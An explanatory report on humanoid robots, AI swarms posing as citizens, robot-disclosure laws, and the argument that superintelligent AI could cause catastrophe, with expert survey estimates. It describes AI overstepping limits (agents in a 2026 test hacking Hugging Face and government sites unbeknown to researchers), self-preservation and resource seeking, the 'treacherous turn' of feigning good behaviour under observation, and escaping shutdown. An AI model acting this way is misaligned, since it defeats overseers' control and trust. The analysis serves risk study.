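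Machines could also protect a democracy. If the program reliably made robots refuse unlawful orders, every robot in the country would refuse them, and no general could find a more willing regiment. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, build those rules into the systems, and have outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. The rules would be hardest to enforce against the people who most need restraining, since a head of government may also control the inspectors.

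A would-be dictator would have reasons to hesitate to rely on robots. They need technicians and workers who supply electricity and spare parts, and these people can go on strike. An enemy who hacked the software could turn the whole force against him at once. As one reply to *AI-enabled coups* points out, the dictator would also have to trust the machines to hand power to him instead of keeping it.

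Armies and police forces have only begun to experiment with humanoids, which are still far from replacing a police force. Early in 2025, a robot from the Chinese company EngineAI accompanied police officers through the streets of Shenzhen, mostly waving and shaking hands. In November 2025, UBTECH won a contract worth 264 million yuan to supply humanoids for a project at China's border with Vietnam, to guide travellers and help with patrols and logistics. Time magazine reported in 2026 that Foundation, an American start-up that markets its Phantom humanoid to armed forces, had sent two to Ukraine for trials.

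Many governments could afford to replace their police with robots. A country of ten million people might have 30,000 police officers. At $70,000 each, the price of UBTECH's industrial Walker, the same number of robots would cost $2.1 billion. But a robot that stacks boxes at half a person's speed can't search a block of flats or control a crowd, and it may be many years before one can. Armed drones and vehicles will probably reduce the need for soldiers sooner, and they don't need to look human to be dangerous. At an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, for example, Chinese troops displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back.

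The force a ruler can exert with robots therefore depends on what the robots can do and how many there are. A humanlike robot could perhaps spy on a protest or impersonate an official, but realistic skin would be of little help in clearing a square. A human body shape might help with stairs and doors. Clerical work is closer to being automated than soldiering is, so a government may be able to replace reluctant officials well before it can replace reluctant troops.

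### False citizens

Artificial people could deceive voters even without rights or weapons. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in the journal Science in January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warn about groups of AI programs that pose as ordinary people on social media. Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to spot because they posted the same message many times. In a swarm, each false person would have a lasting identity, a memory and its own writing style. The programs could join a community, learn what its members care about, test which messages work and coordinate their next steps with little human help.

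The researchers are especially worried about false consensus. People often judge what is true or acceptable partly by what others seem to think. Someone who sees the same opinion from accounts posing as a nurse, a farmer and a retired teacher may take it as three independent pieces of evidence, even though one operator runs all three. Swarms could also harass journalists, or fill the web with text that later AI systems learn from. To defend against swarms, the researchers propose constantly monitoring for coordinated accounts, simulating attacks, and giving people ways to prove they are human without giving up their privacy.

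The article describes a threat and possible remedies, but it doesn't measure how many votes a swarm could change. Earlier campaigns give some reason to doubt that the number would be large. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian accounts that tried to influence Americans on Twitter before the 2016 election. One per cent of users, mostly strong Republicans already, received about 70 per cent of the exposure. The study found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Swarms could be more effective because they could seek out undecided people and hold long conversations with them, but nobody has yet shown that one has decided an election.

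Mass-produced artificial people are the most immediate political danger, because any group with access to a good language model can already run convincing fake people. The danger depends on there being many of them and on their seeming human, which requires only text or a voice. To evaluate Kuhns's claim, we need to ask what a physical body would add to this danger.

A body could add some persuasive power. Li's 2015 survey of experiments found that robots tend to be more persuasive when physically present than on a screen. In a large 1998 experiment in New Haven, Gerber and Green found that canvassers who visited people's homes raised turnout by almost nine percentage points among those they reached, while telephone calls from professional callers had no clear effect. Changing how people vote is much harder. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated the average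 persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections at zero. Robot canvassers might therefore help a party mainly by getting its own supporters to the polls.

Mass-produced artificial people could eventually undermine democracy by canvassing voters cheaply. On the earlier assumptions, a $20,000 robot costs about $975 a month, including upkeep. If it held 40 conversations a day for 30 days, each would cost about 81 cents, compared with $5 for a human who earned $20 an hour and held four conversations an hour. A chatbot would be cheaper still, but it can't visit voters at home. No robot on sale in 2026 could go from house to house through garden gates and up front steps, and voters might shut the door on one they recognised as a machine.

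A companion robot would already be in its owner's home, and its maker could exploit the owner's attachment to win votes as well as to sell upgrades. Although a party that secretly controlled 20,000 such robots would reach few voters compared with social media, it would reach them through something they trusted, and a smart speaker could be used in much the same way.

Of all artificial people, only robots indistinguishable from humans could fake a crowd in the street. Politicians and reporters treat a large crowd as evidence of public feeling because it is harder to fake than a thousand comments. But people have been paid to fake public support in person. When the energy company Entergy wanted to build a power station in New Orleans, a contractor paid actors to attend public meetings in 2017 and 2018 and show support for it. They received about $60 each, or $200 if they spoke. A robot would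 be a very expensive substitute at those prices, but it wouldn't reveal the scheme. Some of the actors told reporters what they had done, and the city fined Entergy $5 million.

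## Would it be enough to make robots recognisable as robots?

A robot cannot pose as a citizen in a crowd if everybody near it can see that it is a machine. Kuhns proposes that makers put a fixed sign on every humanlike robot, which he calls branding, so that people can tell at once what it is. Whether this would work depends on whether people behave differently once they know, and on who might want to remove the sign.

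### Brands, red flags and bans

Kuhns wants makers to brand robots from the start, in a way that nobody can misread, undo or disguise, and to program them never to hide their nature. Most of his examples come from fiction. The robots in the television series *Humans* have bright green eyes, and those in *Mockingbird* have coloured earlobes. In the film *The Creator*, an open cylinder runs through each robot's head where the ears would be. He also approves of Sophia's bare metal skullcap. Few of these marks meet his own standard, because tinted contact lenses would hide the eyes, a hat the earlobes and a wig the skullcap. The hole through the head would be much harder to disguise, but Kuhns notes that these robots look completely human from the front, where most people would meet them.

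*Turing's Red Flag*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015), proposes a law named after the British act of 1865 that required somebody to carry a red flag in front of every motor vehicle. It would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and each system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. The law would cover driverless cars and poker programs as well as robots. Walsh concedes that robots pretending to be human might make better carers and companions for old people, but he thinks there are more reasons against deception than for it. He also accepts that society might repeal the law once such machines became normal.

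A group of researchers had drafted a milder rule in 2010, at a meeting organised by two British research councils. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) reprint it in *Principles of Robotics* as the fourth of five principles: designers should not deceive vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". In their commentary, they allow a robot to seem to have real intelligence, as long as anyone who deals with it can find out what it is, and they ask whether a visible bar-code or a public register would be enough. A bar-code would not count as marking in Kuhns's sense, because nobody can read one at a glance.

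The drafters worried more about exploitation than about people mistaking robots for humans. A manufacturer might tell the owner of a much-loved robot toy that the toy had needs, then charge for meeting them. Bryson (2016) recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines.

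In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue that designers should build machines that arouse emotions appropriate to the machines' real capacities and moral status. A robot that feels nothing should therefore not have a face designed to win sympathy, even if it is clearly labelled as a robot. But the rule also forbids designs that are too bland. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a conscious system, with all the interests of a human adult, in a plain box. It wants to live, but can only display a routine message asking the user to confirm that the program should be deleted. If such machines ever existed, a law that made every robot look like an appliance could lead people to mistreat them. Freire and colleagues point out that designers can follow the rule only if somebody can assess a machine's moral standing with reasonable confidence.

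The strictest proposal is to ban indistinguishable robots, so that nobody should have to question a stranger or look for a mark on their neck to find out whether they are human. The biggest difference between a ban and a required small mark is how hard each is to evade. Anyone with a marked but otherwise humanlike robot can make it indistinguishable by covering the mark, whereas someone evading a ban on lifelike bodies has to make a convincing face.

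A ban on robots that are indistinguishable from humans would not remove any products from the market in 2026, because no such robots exist. Lawmakers would still have to define "indistinguishable". People may recognise a robot across a table but mistake the same one for a person across a hotel lobby, so a workable ban would need to specify a test, such as whether most people can tell that it is a robot within ten seconds from three metres away.

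### The law at the end of 2026

China's Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, are the rules aimed most directly at humanlike machines. According to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must repeat this in pop-up messages and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind the user how long they have been talking. The draft seems to have been broader, since it would have required a notice at login and every two hours, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*.

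The Standard reports that the Measures also cover humanoid companion robots. This fits their scope, since a U1 that talks to its owner every evening provides continuing emotional interaction. But none of the duties listed by Latham & Watkins concerns the robot's body. The Measures also exclude customer service, so they probably don't apply to a robot receptionist in a hotel, even though a stranger is much more likely to mistake it for a human than an owner is to mistake a companion robot at home. Older Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content remain in force. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes separate standards for humanoid robots, which cover physical safety and responsibility for accidents.

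The regulators evidently didn't expect disclosure to be enough, because the Measures also forbid providers from encouraging dependence, manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, or obstructing anyone who wants to end a conversation. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, which would presumably stop UBTECH from supplying a child with a talking copy of a dead parent.

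Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The article doesn't mention robots, but the Act defines an AI system as "machine-based", which includes one with a body. No notice is needed where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so a robot with a blank visor would usually be exempt. A lifelike robot receptionist would need to give notice, though a spoken sentence would probably be enough.

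Several American states have narrower laws. California's 2019 law on bots forbids people to use them deceptively to sell something or influence a vote, but only online. Its newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. New York requires one at the start of a conversation with an AI companion and at least every three hours after that. Both states exclude systems used only for customer service. Maine's 2025 law fills part of that gap by covering businesses that use a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that could make a customer think it was human. In Utah, a business must generally disclose its AI if a customer clearly asks, but few hotel guests would think to ask whether a humanlike receptionist was a robot.

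| Law | Companion robot at home | Robot hotel receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Covered | Probably excluded |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Covered unless obviously a machine | Covered unless obviously a machine |
| California, companion chatbots | Probably covered if it could mislead | Excluded |
| New York, AI companions | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Maine, chatbots in trade | Covered if it sells something and could mislead | Covered if it could mislead |

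None of these laws requires a mark on a robot's body. The people watching from the sofas would learn nothing from a spoken notice given to the guest who is checking in.

### Does it help to know?

Knowing that a caller is a machine can change what people do. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them loans. Chatbots that did not disclose their identity sold as well as the company's proficient staff and about four times as well as its inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself as a machine at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers who knew were curter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program.

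Disclosure can also make machines less useful. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated game in which both players do best over time if they cooperate. Programs that passed for human were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners learned they were playing with a program. A law requiring robots to be marked would therefore make some helpful robots less effective, as Walsh suspected of robot carers.

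Labels seem to do much less against arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everybody believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, even though participants knew they were talking to a machine. The effect lasted for at least two months.

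These results are compatible, because a customer who hears that a machine is calling can hang up before hearing the argument, whereas participants in the later experiments read or listened to it. People may also have become more used to AI since 2019. A mark would probably protect people better from a robot canvasser at the front door than from a robot companion at home, because the companion's owner has already decided to listen to it. None of these experiments used a robot with a body, so they can't show how people would respond to a marked robot with a lifelike face.

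The evidence on attachment is mixed too. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated the same AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Labelling replies as AI-written therefore makes them somewhat less comforting. But the studies measured reactions to messages, and a label may do less to weaken a bond that has grown over months.

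Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, and Walsh mentions that his secretary asked for privacy while she talked to it. Walsh treats this as a sign that people were already mistaking machines for humans, but by Weizenbaum's account she had watched him work on the program for months. She knew what it was and wanted to confide in it anyway, so her case counts against the remedy Walsh proposes.

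Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe people who give up human relationships and spend large sums on AI companions that they know are software. They worry that a parent might be tempted to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot when their child needs emergency dental care. They also give the example of a conscious box, and doubt that telling users it is a person would move them as much as a frightened face would. If so, a label saying that a frightened face belongs to a machine may not stop people from pitying it.

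People could learn to suppress that pity, but doing so might cause harm. Schwitzgebel and Sebo cite the robot ethicist Kate Darling's suggestion that habitual callousness towards lifelike machines could spread to humans and animals, though they add that nobody yet knows whether it does. That risk is a reason to prefer a plainly mechanical face to a human one marked as a robot's.

A permanent mark has one clear advantage over a spoken notice. An owner with dementia who had forgotten the notice would still see the mark each time they looked at the robot, but they would have to remember what it meant.

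### Who would remove the marks?

Fraudsters have the most obvious reason to remove a mark, but ordinary owners who want to hide one might outnumber them. Someone who buys a companion because it looks human may want to cover the mark when friends visit. A company that lost most of its sales by disclosing that it used machines would also be tempted to hide the fact. Police forces might want unmarked robots for undercover work, and Article 50 already makes an exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

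Walsh compares his proposal to a 2004 California law that requires toy guns displayed in public to be transparent or brightly coloured, so that police officers don't mistake them for real ones. The incentives are different for robots. Anyone who paints a toy gun black puts themselves in danger because police treat it as real, whereas anyone who removed a robot's mark would gain the trust of people, who would treat the robot as human.

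Unmarked robots would also be hard to spot. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,000 is a robot and that 99 per cent of robots keep their marks. Among 100,000 passers-by there would be 99 marked robots and one unmarked. The benefit of the law is that a passer-by without a mark would almost certainly be human. But if observers wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the humans, as in the earlier example, they would suspect about 5,000 people for every unmarked robot. Police could not find that robot by looking at faces, but a bank or a school could put a scale or a scanner at its entrance. A scale alone might detect a robot as light as the male U1.

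Boden and colleagues suggest a register of robots, like the one for cars, that would record who is responsible for each. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes making registration compulsory and requiring makers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. A register would help police find out who was responsible for a robot they had seized after a fraud. It would be less useful for catching a robot in the street, because a robot without its mark looks like a person and doesn't stand out the way a car without a number plate does.

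The factory is probably the best place to enforce the rule. According to The Standard, China had more than 140 makers of humanoid robots in 2025, but far fewer make lifelike ones. Inspectors could examine each lifelike model before it went on sale and require a mark built into the skull, so that removing it would ruin the face. Somebody could still buy a plain humanoid and fit it with a silicone mask, but making the mask move convincingly would take skill.

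Penalties would have to be large enough to matter to those makers. The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 50. According to Latham & Watkins, the highest fine under China's Measures is 200,000 yuan, about a fifth of the price of the most expensive U1, and it applies only to violations that harm somebody's life or health. Chinese regulators can also order a provider to stop its service, which would hurt a robot maker far more.

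### Harms that marking would not prevent

If nearly all robots kept the marks identifying them as robots, people would seldom mistake a robot for a human or a human for a robot. Robots could no longer pose as a crowd of people or impersonate a particular person. But a uniform mark would not help an owner tell her own robot from a burglar's robot of the same model.

Marking might weaken some people's attachment to their companions, but there is too little evidence to rely on this. China's bans on manipulation and on encouraging dependence address that harm more directly, if regulators can tell when a provider has broken them. A mark on a robot's body would make no difference on the internet, where most artificial people are.

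Some receptionists and hosts might keep their jobs if customers preferred a human and could tell humans from robots. Making robots recognisable would not help a warehouse packer, because the employer knows that the robot is a robot and buys it for that reason. A ruler who replaced his police with robots would not need to disguise them. In *Mockingbird*, robots rule even though their coloured earlobes show everyone what they are.

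## How could superintelligent AI cause a catastrophe, and how likely is it?

Marking a robot protects people from mistaking it for a human. People who fear superintelligent AI expect it to be dangerous even to those who know exactly what it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California put it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument they share has five premises:

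1. Engineers can build superintelligent AI.
2. Such a system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Whatever its goals are, it will probably find it useful to acquire resources and keep itself running.
4. A system so much more capable than people could overcome their attempts to stop it.
5. People might never recover from the result.

A superintelligent AI wouldn't have to be conscious or hate people to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concludes that the danger deserves a great deal of preparation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

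### Can anyone build it?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019 with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans but survive only because humans allow it (Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*). A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still win a conflict with them if it was better at planning and science.

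In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman." She argues that a machine without feelings or any sense of its place in the world doesn't exceed humans by finishing tasks faster, just as nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster. She thinks the label teaches people to see themselves as slow machines. Kuhns similarly fears that synthetic people will devalue real ones, but Vallor blames a definition of intelligence rather than lookalike robots.

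Vallor's objection doesn't refute most of the argument. A system can plan a cyberattack without feeling anything, just as a cheetah can catch a person without being superhuman. She also accepts that unreliable AI in infrastructure and defence is dangerous and needs better governance.

### Why would its goals be wrong?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily be wise, as some people hope. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves. But the thesis establishes only that a superintelligent system could have bad goals, so the argument still needs a reason to expect them.

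Russell expects AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours because people can't write down everything they care about. He says that social-media programs designed to maximise clicks learned to manipulate what their users wanted, and that a far more capable machine with an incomplete objective would do far more damage. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers don't write a modern system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. On this view, training a system on even a perfectly written objective might not give it that goal.

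The roboticist Rodney Brooks denies the second premise. He thinks a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that it might understand the trouble and still give it no weight. Current language models offer some support to both views. The models usually understand what a person means by a request, as Brooks would expect, but they won't necessarily act on that understanding.

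Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the third premise, arguing that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Bostrom and Russell answer that a system has a reason to preserve itself even without such an instinct, because it will fail at nearly any goal if somebody switches it off. It also has a reason to seek money and computing power, which usually help it achieve its goal. The strength of these reasons depends on the task. A program that translates one letter and stops gains nothing from a second data centre, but an agent told to maximise a company's profits could gain a lot.

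Bostrom adds that a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. He calls the moment it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good goals. This makes his claim hard to refute by observing behaviour, although researchers can also look for signs of deception in a system's internal workings.

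### Could people stop it?

Russell thinks that people could not "just switch off" a superintelligent system, because it would have foreseen the attempt. He compares this to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. The system might already have copied itself to other computers, stolen money, or persuaded people to act for it, with or without the help of robots. But Go is unusually favourable to a machine, because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change. A system that tried to seize power would have to guess what its opponents knew, and one mistake might reveal its plan.

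The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reject the fourth premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that people can decide how much power a system gets. They expect companies to require that a system work reliably on minor tasks before they use it for anything important, and to restrain it with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. Their case is weaker if competition pushes companies to give systems more access before the controls work.

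The fifth premise is true by definition if everybody dies. If people survive but lose power, the loss is permanent only if the system can keep them from regaining it. A system might kill millions of people and then break down for lack of maintenance, which would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient so that they can recover from failures they didn't prevent. People could also lose control slowly, without any system seizing it.

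### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Most of the new evidence concerns the first premise. METR, a research group in Berkeley, tests AI systems on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each system can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

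The length of tasks that AI could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At a rate between those two, AI would go from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of full-time work within ten months to two years. But these tasks have clear criteria for success, unlike much real work, and a system that fails half of them is unreliable. The measurements also don't measure a system's goals.

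WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR later examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, people may have little time between the first systems that match them and those that far exceed them.

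An international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was cautious about the later premises. Its *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

Later in the year, laboratories disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had acted on outside computer systems without authorisation. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and government websites in the United States and Australia, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI said its models had been intent on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging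 Face might hold the solutions (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Hundreds of agents coordinated, and the researchers running the test didn't know about the attack, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

These incidents support weak forms of the second and third premises. The agents pursued their assigned task by unauthorised means, and they sought access to other computers because it was useful. The incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on monitoring and restricted access, because both safeguards failed at a leading laboratory. But the agents had been told to hack, which made them more likely than most to break into the wrong computer, and OpenAI had tested one model in a version that was less inclined to refuse requests.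 Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents had lasting aims of their own, and people eventually discovered and stopped them.

### Misuse by people

A person could cause a catastrophe with an AI system that did exactly as it was told. Terrorists might use one to develop a biological weapon, or a government might use one to attack another country's power grid. This danger doesn't depend on the second or third premise, and the system wouldn't need to be superintelligent. Making AI more obedient wouldn't reduce the danger unless the system also refused dangerous requests.

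*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, with 272 participants in late 2025. They considered catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, they put the probability of such a catastrophe at 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5 per cent for AI's own dangerous capabilities. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the definition includes events far less severe than extinction.

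NDTV Profit also reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which rated the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols for work with dangerous pathogens. By 2026, the protocols for bacteria scored almost nine out of ten. A terrorist with a good protocol would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Killing everyone would be much harder still, because a disease would have to reach even the most isolated communities.

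A government could also use AI to keep itself in power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. In forecasts that did not assume rapid progress, the experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

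### How likely do people think it is?

In 2023, senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, but surveys have tried to estimate one.

In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

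AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, well before the agent incidents. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

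About 83 per cent of the same researchers thought that AI's help in spreading false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. This fits Dennett's priorities, but it doesn't show which danger has the larger expected loss.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting near-term world events. In its 2022 tournament, which defined extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people, the median expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups thought AI was more likely to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period than to cause extinction. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between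 the groups. The institute asked about deaths on that scale again in spring 2026, and Bloomberg, which considered the institute's surveys the best available evidence, concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were still worryingly high.

People who work on AI safety often give much higher figures. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects responses from other researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50 per cent but no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

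| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
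| Superforecasters (same tournament) | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Experts (same tournament) | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters (same tournament) | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | Within ten years | Over 10% |

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

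Some of these figures are estimates of different things. If everybody lived comfortably under machines that nobody could overrule, AI Impacts would count that as a catastrophe but the Forecasting Research Institute would not. The time frames also differ, even between reports of the same person's view. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would end humanity within thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports his estimate as 10 per cent, potentially within a decade.

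Mean estimates can also mislead. The AI Impacts means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, if nine people say 5 per cent and a tenth says 95 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the mean is 14 per cent.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answer. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2098. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic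 Risks*. Portfolio cites another study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers were free to name any main concern and only 3 per cent named existential risk. Researchers who named something else may still think an existential catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance of happening.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard that came to hear about AI extinction and gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent before the event began. AI Impacts received replies from only about a tenth of the researchers it invited. Worried researchers may have been keener to reply, and sceptics like Dietterich may have stayed away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about how fast their own field will advance. Staff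 at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the structure of the argument, because differences over each premise multiply. If all five premises must be true, the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent gets about 33 per cent for the conclusion (0.8⁵), while someone who gives every premise 40 per cent gets about 1 per cent (0.4⁵). A twofold difference on each premise becomes a 32-fold difference on the conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method with six premises in 2021 and got about 5 per cent by 2070, but later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

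Nobody can check these numbers against past cases. Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, which gives a low answer for an event that has never happened. Their record on AI is poor so far. In the 2022 tournament they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI did so in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust their low estimates of how fast AI will advance, but they could still be right that people will keep control. The safety researchers at AI companies know more about the newest systems, but many of them took those jobs because they were already worried. Estimates of a few per cent by 2100 and of more than 10 per cent both seem defensible, but it is hard to see what evidence could justify 0.01 per cent or 99 per cent.

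### Pauses, inspectors and limits

Developers had begun to slow some of their own work by December 2026. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

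The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate. A company that worked twice as fast as the year before, but stopped work for six weeks, would still make about 77 per cent more progress over the year. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, so it didn't stop completely. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can confirm either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since the company had also mentioned a delay in its investor prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

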